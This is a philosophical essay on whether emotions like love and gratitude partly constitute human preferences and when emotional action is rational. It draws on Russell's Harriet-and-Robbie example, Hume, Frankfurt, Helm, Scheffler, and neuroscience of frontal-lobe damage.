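# Emotions as part of human preferences, and when acting on emotion is rational

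## The distinction and the ideas it rests on

Some emotions seem to be part of what a person wants. Someone who loves a child wants the child to do well, and it is hard to separate the love from the wanting. Other emotions seem to interfere with what a person wants, as when a man in a temper says something that spoils an evening he had looked forward to all week. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how reason and emotion share control of action. Economists and psychologists try to work out what people want from what they choose, and an angry choice may be poor evidence. More recently, some computer scientists have faced the same problem because they hope to build machines that learn human preferences by observing behaviour.

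### Russell's passage

One of these computer scientists, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, briefly states the distinction in *Human Compatible* (2019, pp. 234–235), a book on keeping intelligent machines under human control. He writes that emotion often drives what people do, and that this is sometimes a good thing. Love and gratitude, he says, are "of course partially constitutive of our preferences", which means that they are part of what our preferences are, rather than causes or signs of them. He adds that acts guided by these emotions can be rational even when the person has not fully deliberated. Other emotional responses lead to acts that people recognise as less than rational only afterwards.

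In Russell's example, ten-year-old Alice will not do as she is told. Harriet, evidently her mother, is angry and frustrated, slaps her, and may regret it at once. Robbie, a robot whose job is to learn what Harriet wants, sees the slap and has to interpret it. Russell thinks Robbie should attribute it to anger, frustration and a lack of self-control rather than deliberate sadism, "typically, although not in all cases". The qualification is right, since some people who hit children do enjoy it. To make the attribution correctly, Robbie needs a working knowledge of what causes human emotions, how they develop as events unfold, and how they affect action. Russell thinks machines start at a disadvantage because they cannot simulate an experience internally to find out what emotion it would cause.

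The attribution matters because of what Robbie is for. In Russell's scheme the machine has no aim except to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A few pages earlier he gives a simple formula for the way one person's preferences take in the welfare of another. Applied to Harriet and Alice it reads:

*U*(Harriet) = *w*(Harriet) + *C* × *w*(Alice)

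Here *w* is each person's own well-being, *U* is Harriet's utility (a number for how well an outcome satisfies her preferences), and *C* is what Russell calls a caring factor. If *C* is positive, Harriet will give up some of her own comfort for Alice's sake. If *C* is negative, she gets satisfaction from Alice's suffering even when it brings her nothing else, which Russell calls negative altruism. A slap taken at face value is evidence for a low *C*, perhaps one below zero, but a slap understood as an outburst leaves the estimate of *C* roughly where it was. A robot that wrongly took the slap at face value would go on to serve a loving mother as if she were cruel.

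Russell gives a parallel case without emotion. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. He wanted to win but could not find the right move, so it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. Harriet's lapse is odder because she had nothing to calculate. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell listed lost tempers and weakness of will separately from limits on computation. He also said that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must assume a "minimal rationality", meaning that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Not hitting one's child seems to be an obvious choice, so an observer who relied on that assumption alone would misread acts like Harriet's.

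Russell's few sentences contain at least five claims, and they need different kinds of support.

1. Love and gratitude are part of what a person's preferences consist of.
2. An act from such an emotion can be rational though the person did not think it through.
3. Some other emotional acts are less than rational, as the people who did them see afterwards.
4. An observer should usually explain an act like the slap by the emotion and by weak self-control, without supposing that the person wanted the harm.
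5. Emotions are evidence of preferences, even where the acts they lead to are irrational. (Harriet is angry over Alice's homework because she badly wants Alice to do well.)

The last of these also appears in the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, where Russell writes in a single line that emotional states both affect behaviour and reveal preferences. Earlier in the book, he argues in more detail that acts can be rational without deliberation. He defines a rational action as the one with the highest expected utility, whether or not anybody calculates that utility. Blinking as a finger approaches the eye is rational in this sense, though it involves no calculation. Similarly, suppose a cyclist without brakes has to hit one wall at ten miles per hour or another at twenty. The slower crash is provably the rational choice under two assumptions: the cyclist prefers lesser injuries to greater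 ones, and for any given level of injury, a higher speed makes exceeding it more likely. Neither the proof nor the cyclist's choice requires numerical calculation.

Russell gives no argument for the claim about love and gratitude beyond "of course". The works he cites in the notes to these pages are about the neuroscience of emotion and computers that detect it, not about this claim. The cyclist example shows that an act can be rational even if it is done without thinking. But to show that an act of love is rational, one must already count the love, or what it makes the person care about, among the ends by which Russell measures the act. If Harriet's anger counted among her ends in the same way, the slap would serve them and would be rational too. Whether an emotion is nice can't settle whether it counts, because Russell himself treats envy and pride as parts of people's preferences and describes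 both as working in much the same way as sadism.

### What a preference is

Russell explains preference with a thought experiment. Someone watches two films, each showing a future life they might lead, in such detail that watching is as good as living it. They could then say which life they prefer, or that they are indifferent. Preferences in this sense are about whole lives, including other people's lives, so love is part of preference. Everyday choices between half-described options, such as a school-leaver's wavering between "librarian" and "coal miner", give indirect evidence of these preferences but are "not constitutive" of them. Russell still thinks a preference that could affect no actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless.

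Other writers use "preference" differently. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without any reference to the mind. On the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X is at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The ranking an observer infers from a person's choices is called their revealed preference. Harriet slapped her daughter when she could have held back, so slapping ranks at least as high as holding back. On other evenings she holds back, so the reverse is also true. Together, these choices imply that she is indifferent between hitting her daughter and not hitting her, which nobody who knew her would believe. The observer can avoid this conclusion by treating a slap in anger and a slap in cold blood as different options, but that brings her state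 of mind back into the definition.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks that preferences are primarily states of mind. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four everyday meanings of the word: enjoying one thing more than another (his dog prefers ground beef to dry food), judging one thing better than another, favouring some group, and simply choosing the soup over the salad. He argues that economists should use the word for a total ranking, a judgment of what is better given every consideration the person thinks relevant. A partial evaluation compares things in only one respect. Harriet may well judge the slap better in one respect, as a way of showing who is in charge, but worse overall. Hausman adds, however, that total rankings determine choices unless there is a mistake in execution, which makes the slap puzzling. Either slapping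 was at the top of Harriet's total ranking for a second or two, or her ranking never changed and something went wrong in acting on it.

Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's definition even for economics, because he thinks economists do not need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman seeks. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, stands by it. An economist who only wants to predict demand can perhaps leave the dispute unresolved, but whether love is *part of* a preference depends on what sort of thing a preference is. An emotion could be part of a state of mind, but not of a pattern of choices, whose parts are choices. Russell's claim therefore has a chance of being true only if "preference" means a ranking in the mind, as distinct from "revealed preference", the observer's reconstruction of that ranking.

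Philosophers also use an idealised sense of "preference" when they want to connect preference with a person's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those the person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Harriet's wish to slap would hardly qualify, which makes the definition attractive to people who want to discount that wish. But the words "in a calm mood" exclude anger by stipulation, so a theorist who defines preference this way has not found out anything about anger. The same words might exclude the wishes of a parent frantic with worry for a sick child, which look much more like an expression of love than an interference with it. The encyclopedia also raises the practical objection that there seems to be no easy way to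 work out a person's idealised preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

### What an emotion is

Most accounts of emotion draw on some combination of four components: an appraisal, in which the person takes the situation to matter in a certain way; a feeling; a change in the body; and a tendency to act. For example, Harriet takes Alice's refusal as defiance, feels angry, tenses and flushes, and is ready to strike. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle already counted evaluations, pleasure or pain, bodily changes and motivations among the components of emotion.

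Theorists disagree over which component defines an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* begins with William James, who held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, so that people are "angry because we strike" rather than striking because they are angry. The usual evidence against him is a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer. They injected people with epinephrine, which arouses the body, and put each of them in a room with an actor who behaved either angrily or in a silly, euphoric way. Participants tended to interpret their arousal as anger when the actor was angry and as euphoria when the actor was euphoric. Many concluded that the body supplies only general arousal and that thought determines which emotion it becomes. That conclusion was too strong, because later work found that a limited number of emotions have distinct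 bodily profiles, but such profiles still do not distinguish guilt from embarrassment or shame. Among psychologists who start from appraisal, Richard Lazarus held that the appraisal determines which emotion a person has, while Nico Frijda held that the readiness to act that follows the appraisal determines it.

Appraisal also explains how an emotion can be mistaken. When we fear something, we see it as dangerous, so fear of a snarling guard dog is fitting and fear of a shih-tzu is not. When we are angry at something, we see it as a slight or an offence, so Harriet's anger is fitting if Alice really was defying her, and unfitting if Alice had not heard. A fitting emotion need not lead to a sensible act, so Harriet could still be wrong to hit Alice even if her anger is fitting.

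Love does not fit this scheme well. It needs a particular person as its target, but philosophers have had little success in finding a proposition for it to be about, in the way that Harriet is angry *that* Alice disobeyed. And a mother who is asleep still loves her child, though at that moment she appraises nothing, feels nothing and has no tendency to do anything. Her love is a sentiment, a lasting emotional attachment that shows itself in many episodes, such as worry when the child is late, pride at the school play, and also anger. An emotional episode is short and has a current object, like being angry at Alice this evening. Sentiments also differ from character traits such as irascibility. Seneca, in *On Anger*, compared the difference between an angry man and an irascible man to that between a drunken man and a drunkard. Unlike love, which is for a particular person, irascibility makes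 a man apt to be angry with anybody.

Russell uses love and gratitude as examples of preference, and a flash of anger as an example of irrational action. Love is a sentiment, gratitude may be a sentiment or a momentary feeling, and a flash of anger is an episode. A fair comparison would also include lasting anger and sudden love. A grudge can organise a person's plans for years, and Harriet, overcome with tenderness at bedtime, may promise Alice a pony she cannot afford and regret it by breakfast. Russell's cases alone don't show whether love and anger differ because of the emotions they are or because of how long they last.

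### What makes an act rational

"Rational", like "preference", has several meanings. An act may be rational because it serves the person's ends, which is Russell's official sense, with utility as the measure. It may be rational because it agrees with the person's better judgment, meaning their view of which option is best, all things considered. Acting intentionally against that judgment is akrasia, or weakness of will, which Plato and Aristotle attributed to conflict between emotion and reason. Or an act may be rational because it responds to the reasons there are, whatever the person wants or believes. In this third sense, a man who runs from a burning house acts rationally and a man who runs from a harmless spider does not, even if he is just as frightened and sincerely judges that he should run.

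The slap as Russell describes it probably fails all these standards at once, which makes it a persuasive illustration but a poor way to tell the standards apart. If the details change slightly, the slap can meet one standard and fail the others. Suppose Harriet most wants quiet this evening, and a slap gets it for her. The slap then serves her existing ends, but it is still akratic if she thinks it wrong to hit children, and the pain and fright of a ten-year-old still count against it whatever Harriet wants.

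Suppose instead that Harriet grew up believing that a good parent slaps a defiant child. When she slaps Alice, she is following her better judgment, so she shows no weakness of will. But if the slap makes Alice sullen and secretive, it still defeats Harriet's own ends. Now suppose that Harriet has the same belief and raises her hand, but sees Alice's face and feels too much tenderness to go through with it. She has been weak by her own standards, but her tenderness has led her to do what she actually had most reason to do.

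Russell does not say which standard he means when he calls emotional acts "less than rational". His theory suggests that the standard is the person's ends. But his evidence in the example is Harriet's regret, a judgment she makes after the act, and such a judgment may not show that the act was irrational when she did it.

### Hume's calm and violent passions

The contrast is much older than Russell. David Hume drew a version of it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Book 2, Part 3, Section 3. Philosophers know the section best for its argument that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and so can never oppose a passion. Hume therefore had to explain why people feel as though their reason struggles with their passions. He answered that some passions are calm, and disturb the mind so little that people know them more by their effects than by any feeling, and mistake them for reason.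 Other passions are violent. When someone injures him, Hume writes, he often feels a violent resentment that makes him want the offender punished, apart from any advantage to himself. He held that both kinds can move the will, and that what people call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones.

This fits Harriet rather well. Hume even names kindness to children among the calm passions, and for a moment hers gives way to a violent one. Hume would not conclude from this that the slap was contrary to reason. He thought a passion could be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads the person to choose means that will not achieve their end, and neither may be true of Harriet. He distinguishes calm from violent passions by how much commotion they cause, and a calm passion can be as foolish as a violent one.

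Hume also doesn't sort the emotions as Russell's examples would suggest. He lists benevolence, resentment, the love of life, and kindness to children as calm passions that nature has implanted in people. A few lines later, he uses resentment as his example of a violent passion. At the start of Book 2, he had put love among the violent passions, together with hatred, while admitting that the division was far from exact. On Hume's version, each emotion can be calm or violent, so resentment can guide a person as quietly and steadily as kindness does, and love can be as violent as rage.

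## What it means for love or gratitude to be part of a preference

Hume's observation that love can be violent does not count against Russell, since a violent love could be part of a person's preferences as easily as a calm one. Russell claims that an emotion can be part of a preference. It is easier to establish that an emotion can cause a preference, be evidence of it, or be the thing the person prefers.

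### Part, cause, evidence and object

Harriet has a preference that Alice should do well. If love is part of that preference, a full account of what it is for Harriet to rank Alice's good so highly has to mention the love, just as a full account of a wall has to mention its bricks. If love only causes the preference, the ranking is a separate fact about Harriet and might last after the love had gone. Love is evidence of the preference when Harriet's panic at Alice being an hour late shows an onlooker, and perhaps Harriet herself, how much Alice matters to her. Love is the object of a preference when Harriet wants Alice to feel loved, or wants to go on loving Alice.

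Suppose Daniel's neighbour Ruth drove him to hospital three times a week all winter, and he wants to repay her. His gratitude may be part of that wish. Or a rush of thankfulness in February may have caused him to decide to repay her, so that he still means to in June, when he no longer feels anything in particular. The lump in his throat when he talks about Ruth is evidence of the wish. If he instead wants to feel grateful, because he thinks a decent man would, or to stop feeling uncomfortable about owing her something, then his preference is about a feeling.

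An emotion can be both part of a preference and evidence of it, just as a fever is both part of an illness and evidence of it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt accepted that emotions are evidence but denied that they are constituents. In a passage that Nimtz (2000) quotes, he grants that feelings "more or less reliably indicate" what a person considers important, but he locates what is essential in the will.

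Cynics favour the object relation, and hold that parents help their children for the sake of the warm feeling. Samuel Scheffler (2012) challenges this view with a thought experiment in *The Afterlife*. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent, even though they would not live to see it. The cynic can reply that the thought is distressing now, but Scheffler answers that we would have nothing to be distressed about if the event did not matter to us. Similarly, a mother who makes a will may take comfort in signing it, but only because she wants her daughter to be all right.

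An obvious test of whether an emotion is part of a preference is to remove the emotion and see whether the preference survives. If the preference is unchanged, the emotion was not part of it. If the preference disappears, the emotion may have been part of it, or it may only have been a cause that sustained it, as a power station keeps a lamp lit without being part of the lamp.

### From caring to ranking

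Philosophers who defend constitution usually argue by way of caring. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To care about something is, at least in part, to be disposed to a connected pattern of emotions about it: fear when something threatens it, relief when it is safe, grief at its loss.
2. Caring about something includes ranking outcomes by how that thing fares in them.
3. So the emotions are part of what the ranking consists in.

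Bennett Helm defends the first step in detail in *Freedom of the Heart*. He thinks it makes no sense to say that people care about a thing if nothing that happened to it, good or bad, would ever move them. A single emotion is not enough, because it may be isolated. Caring requires a pattern that would continue in new circumstances. Someone who cares about a goal wants it, fears for it when it is in danger, hopes when it comes within reach, gets angry at people who obstruct it and is frustrated by repeated failure. The pattern is rational, in Helm's sense, because the person ought to respond when the thing they care about is affected and ought not to respond when it isn't. For example, a mother who was terrified while her child was missing ought to feel relief when the child walks in. In *Emotional Reason* (2001), Helm argues more generally that such patterns of emotion constitute what it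 is for anything to matter to a person.

The second step is less controversial. Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If Harriet said she cared about Alice but did not mind whether Alice was well or ill, nobody would believe her.

As it stands, though, the conclusion does not follow. A car includes an engine and seats, but the seats are not part of the engine. Caring might likewise include both emotions and a ranking, with the ranking as a separate component. The argument needs the further premise that nothing would count as the person's ranking apart from the pattern that the emotions help to form. The argument also makes a smaller slip between its first step and its last. The first step is about *dispositions* to emotions, which Harriet has even while she is asleep. At best, the argument could show that her susceptibility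 to fear and relief is part of her preference. Her fear on a particular evening would be a manifestation of that preference.

Helm supplies something like the missing premise. He holds that a person's desires and emotions about a thing must be "by and large in sync", because we could not make sense of the thing being worth pursuing for that person if it were never appropriate for them to respond to it emotionally, or vice versa. Caring, he says, just is a consistent pattern in both. On this account, Harriet's wanting Alice to recover and her worrying about the fever belong to one structure, and neither would be what it is without the other.

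This is persuasive for large matters but less so for small ones. Harriet may slightly prefer one of two good schools for Alice because the bus is more direct, yet have no tendency to feel anything about it. Her general concern for Alice perhaps lies behind the choice, but the comparison itself is a judgment.

Emotions come in degrees, but it is difficult to read a person's ranking of outcomes from those degrees alone. Gerald Clore (2005), in *For Love or Money*, describes a psychological theory he developed with Andrew Ortony and Allan Collins, in which fear is more intense the more undesirable an event is and the more likely it is. Harriet may worry more about a probable scraped knee than about a very improbable death, though she would accept any number of scraped knees to prevent the death. To recover her ranking from her fears, we would have to separate badness from likelihood, which her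 fears combine. So emotions can be only part of what the ranking consists in, which is consistent with Russell's claim because he says only "partially".

Two other accounts of caring support the first step but differ over what else caring involves. In *Caring and Internality*, Agnieszka Jaworska (2007) points out that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care, although they may be unable to reflect on their own motives. She builds caring out of emotions, emotional predispositions and desires that unfold together over time. Caring, she writes, "imbues the object with importance" (quoted in Wonderly 2016), and that importance can support stable intentions and plans. This matters for Russell's claim because a passing impulse doesn't give its object that kind of importance. If Jaworska is right, love can organise a person's choices over years even if the person never decided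 that it should, and people who aren't articulate adults can also have preferences in which emotion plays a part.

Scheffler's account of valuing requires more. Summarising his essay "Valuing" (2010), he says that a person who values something normally believes it is valuable, is susceptible to various emotions about it depending on the circumstances, and is disposed both to experience those emotions as merited and to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action. In the 3:AM interview *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, he notes that this rules out any view on which valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing.

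The requirement that the emotions seem merited separates valuing from a phobia, since a man with a phobia of moths reliably feels fear and relief but may think these reactions absurd. The belief requirement is more doubtful, because parents can love a child in whom they see little merit. Scheffler also lists susceptibility to emotion alongside the treatment of facts as reasons, so his account does not by itself fill the gap in the argument. Emotion is plainly part of a preference if "preference" means the whole syndrome, but on his list it might only accompany a preference if the word means a total ranking of the sort Hausman recommends.

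### Love without feeling at its centre

Frankfurt (2000) thought that love shapes preferences through the will. *Some Mysteries of Love* describes love as a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what one loves. Love is essentially "neither affective nor cognitive", he says, but volitional, a structure of the will that guides how the lover orders purposes and priorities. Strong feelings often come with love, but he does not think them essential. He considers the love of parents for infants and small children the purest case among human relationships, and distrusts romance as an example because its vivid elements distract from the analysis.

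Nor does Frankfurt think that parents love their children because the children are valuable. He loved his own before he knew anything much about them, and suspects that he would continue if they turned out "ferociously wicked". Their value to him comes from the love. (This is also the best counterexample to Scheffler's requirement of belief, unless one counts the belief that the children are valuable *to him*.)

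In his 2004 Tanner Lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says that love is "constituted by desires, intentions, commitments, and the like". If so, Russell's sentence about love is true almost by definition, since standing desires and commitments are naturally part of a person's preferences. But the sentence then doesn't support the more interesting claim that *emotions* are part of preferences, because love would not be an emotion. In *Is Love an Emotion?*, Pismenny and Prinz (2017) reach the same conclusion about romantic love, which they find fits none of the main theories of emotion. In *Five Theses About Caring*, Aaron Smuts argues that caring is not an emotion and can't be reduced to belief or desire either.

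Frankfurt also thinks that merely having a desire does not give someone a reason to satisfy it. The person still has to settle whether to identify with the desire or dissociate themselves from it. Identifying with it means giving its satisfaction some place, however low, in the order of their preferences, while dissociating means giving it no place. His example is a father who adores his son and suddenly feels a desire to kill him. Frankfurt thinks the father has no reason at all to kill his son, not even a weak one that is outweighed by his reasons for keeping him alive. On this view, whether a feeling becomes part of a person's preferences depends entirely on the stance they take towards it, not on its warmth or strength.

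Helm objects that this kind of endorsement is neither sufficient nor necessary for caring. Someone can wholeheartedly want to be moved by a desire to help the victims of a distant famine and still not really care about them. A spurned parent may wish he cared less about his child, and may question his feelings, yet still care. A housewife may take great pride in keeping house well without ever having asked herself whether she wanted to do it. Jaworska's young children pose the same problem for any theory that requires reflection.

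These objections apply mainly to Frankfurt's account of caring as an endorsed desire. They are weaker against his account of love, which says that love is involuntary and that a person can regret it. The remaining dispute is whether a steady concern for someone, without any emotion, would be love. Frankfurt's kind of theory can explain why we expect the feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes emotions, on this view, as consequences of the lover's desires. People are crushed when a strong desire is disappointed, so a lover is crushed when things go badly for the beloved. Helm treats the same vulnerability as part of the caring. Both descriptions fit the ordinary parent equally well, and they lead to different conclusions only in unusual cases.

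David Velleman's theory is further from Russell's. Following Kant, Velleman ties love to the worth that every person has as a rational being. Respect is the minimum response we owe to that worth, and love is the optional maximum, in which our emotional defences come down and we become vulnerable to someone. Velleman thinks love normally causes concern and sympathy but can exist without them. For example, someone may love a meddlesome relative without wanting to be with him or to promote his welfare. If that is possible, love isn't part of any preference for the beloved's good, since someone could have the love without the preference.

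The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the wish to benefit the relative may be present but outweighed by a stronger wish to avoid him. This seems the better description. If a man heard that the relative was seriously ill and did not mind at all, we would begin to doubt that he loved him. Velleman's view also has trouble explaining why disappointment seems warranted when a loved one loses a race, but equal disappointment for a stranger does not. The natural explanation is that we love one and not the other. Velleman cannot easily say this, because he has already used emotional vulnerability to explain what love is.

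Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), agrees that there are reasons for love, but finds them in a shared history. Harriet has reason to love Alice because Alice is her daughter. If Alice's good qualities were the reason, Harriet would have as much reason to love any child with the same qualities, and more reason to love a child with better ones. Kolodny counts emotional vulnerability as part of valuing a person, so his theory allows love to be part of a preference. Another girl with the same well-being would fit Russell's formula for Harriet's utility as well as Alice does, but on Kolodny's view, part of what Harriet cares about is that Alice is her daughter.

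### Emotions that presuppose concerns

Much psychology of emotion studies the opposite influence, that of values on emotions. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, call a person's mentally represented goals, norms and values their "value structure", and report broad agreement that value structures help to trigger emotions. They attribute some version of this view to Paul Ekman, Richard Lazarus, Nico Frijda, Klaus Scherer, Keith Oatley and Andrew Ortony, among others. Lazarus, for example, thought that the innate trigger for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine". A person can apply that description only if they already have views about what is demeaning and who counts as theirs.

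In Clore's theory, emotions depend on a person's goals, standards and tastes. For example, a snake in the house distresses most people, while a grasshopper distresses few. People get angry when they attend to both an undesirable outcome and a blameworthy action, and their anger grows the more undesirable the outcome is and the more blameworthy the action. An outcome is undesirable only relative to what the person wants. So when Harriet is angry that Alice has not done her homework, Harriet's preference that Alice should do well helps make the undone homework the object of her anger. In this sense the preference is part of the anger, not the other way round.

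Sripada and Stich's claim covers many emotions, though perhaps not all, because, as they mention, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found pathways in the brain that can set off an emotion without higher cognition. But Harriet's anger about homework and Daniel's gratitude are hardly reflexes. Even Scheffler, who counts emotions among the components of valuing, relies on the reverse order in his asteroid argument when he says that the distress requires something that matters.

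Helm holds that emotions presuppose caring and that caring presupposes emotions. This is not a vicious circle if each single emotion presupposes caring, while caring presupposes the whole pattern of emotions. Similarly, a judge in a common law system decides a case by existing law, and that law consists largely of such decisions. No single decision makes the law, and most decisions can be right or wrong by it. Likewise, Harriet's fear tonight can be a response to something that already matters to her, even though its mattering consists partly in her readiness to feel fears like this one.

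The distinction between episodes and sentiments makes the combination even easier. Rossi et al. hold that valuing something means having a sentiment towards it, and that each type of sentiment is a different way of valuing. We can then say that love is a sentiment, and so a way of valuing Alice, while fear and anger on her behalf are episodes that presuppose that love.

The two directions are harder to reconcile if the reverse view is about causes. In Sripada and Stich's model, a value structure is a mental representation that helps produce emotions through appraisal. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, so if Harriet's preference is the stored representation, the emotions it produces are not part of it, however regular they are. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, 2020) proposes a related view, that valuing is an attitude akin to desire which *grounds*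 stable dispositions to feel and to act. An attitude that grounds these dispositions isn't obviously made up of them. This view has the advantage of explaining why a parent's emotions fit together, since they have a common source.

Someone who thinks emotions partly constitute a preference can reply that it is unclear what the source of those emotions would be without the things it produces. Suppose a stored item in Harriet's brain carried the label "Alice's good: very important" but had no tendency to make her worry, rejoice, plan, attend or choose. It would not be a preference. An item counts as a preference because of what it does, and some of what it does is emotional. This seems right, but it shows only that *some* of these tendencies are needed, and planning and choosing might be enough without the emotions.

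Helm's account also raises a problem for Russell's contrast between good and bad emotions. The pattern that constitutes caring about someone includes anger at whoever stands in the way of her good. If Harriet could never become angry on Alice's behalf, whether at a negligent driver or a bullying teacher, she would seem to care less about her, or to care in an odd way. So a disposition to anger may be as much a part of her preference for Alice's good as a disposition to tenderness is. It would not follow that the slap expresses that preference. One episode produced the slap, and a parent can value her daughter in the way Helm describes and still express it very badly.

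### Whether exact repayment is enough

Gratitude is a harder case than love, and Russell's "of course" is less convincing for it. Suppose Daniel has a brother, Martin, whom Ruth also drove to hospital one winter. Martin works out what the petrol and her time were worth and pays exactly that much to have her roof mended, but he feels nothing towards her. Daniel pays for an identical repair and is deeply grateful. Do the brothers have the same preference?

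Their choices so far are the same, but a preference also covers outcomes that have not come up. If Ruth's insurance pays for the roof before Martin can, he looks for another way to transfer the sum. Once he has transferred it, he has no more reason to visit Ruth if she falls ill the next year than to visit anyone else in the street. Daniel would visit. He would also be glad if Ruth won the lottery, though that would neither discharge his debt nor increase it. So Martin's preference is for being even with Ruth, while Daniel's is partly for Ruth's good. Gratitude is a good indication of this difference because it tends to bring goodwill.

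Martin could instead rank every outcome for Ruth exactly as Daniel does, while still feeling nothing. He would visit her and put her recovery above the same inconveniences because he firmly believes that this is how to treat a benefactor. If a preference is a ranking, he and Daniel would then have the same one, so gratitude is not essential to having it. Gratitude might still partly constitute the preference in Daniel's case, just as oak partly constitutes a particular table even though other tables are made of steel.

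Ruth may notice the difference and prefer Daniel's roof. People often want the feeling along with the benefit, and a grateful person often wants the benefactor to know that he is grateful. If outcomes include the spirit in which someone gives, then Daniel ranks "repaying Ruth and meaning it" above "repaying Ruth", and gratitude is part of what he prefers. But this is the object relation again, since a person can want to be grateful and fail to be.

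Helm, in a 2018 paper on the social function of gratitude, gives another reason to think that exact repayment leaves something out. He regards gratitude as a commitment to shared norms about how people ought to show respect for each other, and as an invitation to others to make the same commitment. Martin's bank transfer repays what he owes, but it need not commit him to those norms. If Helm is right, gratitude includes a standing commitment that affects how a person ranks future conduct, towards Ruth and towards others. This gives gratitude a better claim to be part of preference than a warm feeling on a February morning has. But that claim rests mainly on the commitment, and Frankfurt would say that commitments belong to the will.

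For gratitude, then, causation is often the most natural account. A momentary gratitude prompts a wish to repay, and the wish lasts because the person remembers the kindness and has formed an intention. A lasting gratitude that keeps Daniel attentive to Ruth's welfare is more like love, and the argument for constitution applies to it about as well as it applies to love. (Economists have formal models in which people care about others' payoffs or return kindness for kindness, but these describe the ranking and are silent on what it is made of.)

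### A parent who feels nothing

A numb parent is a test case for the accounts that agree about the ordinary parent. A mother with severe depression gets up at six, makes her son's packed lunch, checks his homework and takes his temperature when he looks flushed. She feels no fear when it reaches 39 degrees and no relief when it falls. If someone offered to relieve her of these tasks in a way that would harm him, she would refuse. She evidently prefers that he do well.

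This case is no problem for Frankfurt, since the mother's will is still ordered around her son. A defender of constitution has to say more. One reply is that depression *masks* her emotional dispositions without removing them, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile though it does not break when dropped. This reply is supported by the fact that the feelings may return when the depression lifts, and for this child in particular. Some parents in this condition are also distressed at feeling nothing for their children. Helm describes shame and guilt about what one feels as emotions through which a person cares about their own caring, so this distress would suggest that the pattern is disrupted but not altogether gone.

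Another reply is that the emotions are only part of the preference, so it can survive without them. The mother's planning, vigilance and judgment that the boy's health comes before her rest may be enough to keep the ranking in place.

Both replies are reasonable for an illness that passes, but they don't help much if the numbness is permanent. Suppose that after an injury the mother will never again feel anything about her son, whatever happens to him, but she still chooses for him exactly as before. The comparison with wrapped glass no longer applies, because she has lost the disposition to feel. Helm would have to say that she does not care about him, since he thinks caring makes no sense without the possibility of an emotional response.

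His account does cover people who act for others without yet caring about them. In one example, an executive devoted to his career resolves to take an interest in his family. At first he has to force himself to go to his daughter's soccer games. If the effort succeeds, he later comes to look forward to them, fear a late goal by the other team and get angry with the referee. Until then, he wills something he does not care about. The injured mother would be in a similar position, except that she used to care.

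But if Helm describes her this way, that undermines the original argument, because she still ranks outcomes by how her son fares without having the emotional pattern. The missing premise, that nothing would count as a person's ranking apart from that pattern, is therefore false as a general claim. This again leaves the modest version, that in most parents the ranking consists partly of emotional dispositions, while in her it consists of something else. Anyone who finds even this too generous can say that the emotions only ever accompanied the ranking. The example does not settle which view is right, since it specifies that the ranking stays the same but not what it consisted of before.

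Such a person might not be possible, because anyone who had really lost their emotional responses might also choose differently. Studies of brain injury are relevant to this question.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

The best-known patient is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a successful businessman and a good husband. Surgeons removed a tumour pressing on his frontal lobes, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could not manage his life. At work he might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad venture and went through two divorces. He described all this with detachment, and told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. In the laboratory he could think of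 plenty of responses to a social problem and foresee their consequences, but said he still would not know what to do.

Damasio concluded that bodily feelings help people choose by marking some options as bad or good before they have reasoned everything through. Clore cites patients of this kind in support of the view that emotion may be necessary for reasonable decisions. Damasio's claim is about how feelings causally guide choice, and it doesn't establish that Elliot lost his preferences along with his feelings. Elliot is also just one man, and his injury may also have harmed his ability to plan, set priorities among tasks or stop deliberating.

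Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, studied simple preferences in people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower, inner part of the front of the brain, above the eyes. Earlier experiments on people with this damage had mostly used gambles, which a person might do badly at because of trouble with risk or with learning the odds. Fellows and Farah asked people only which of two familiar items they preferred, over many pairs, and counted inconsistencies such as choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A. They compared 21 people with damage in various parts of the frontal lobes with 19 healthy people of similar age and education. Those with ventromedial damage were significantly more inconsistent than the healthy group, while those with frontal damage elsewhere performed normally.

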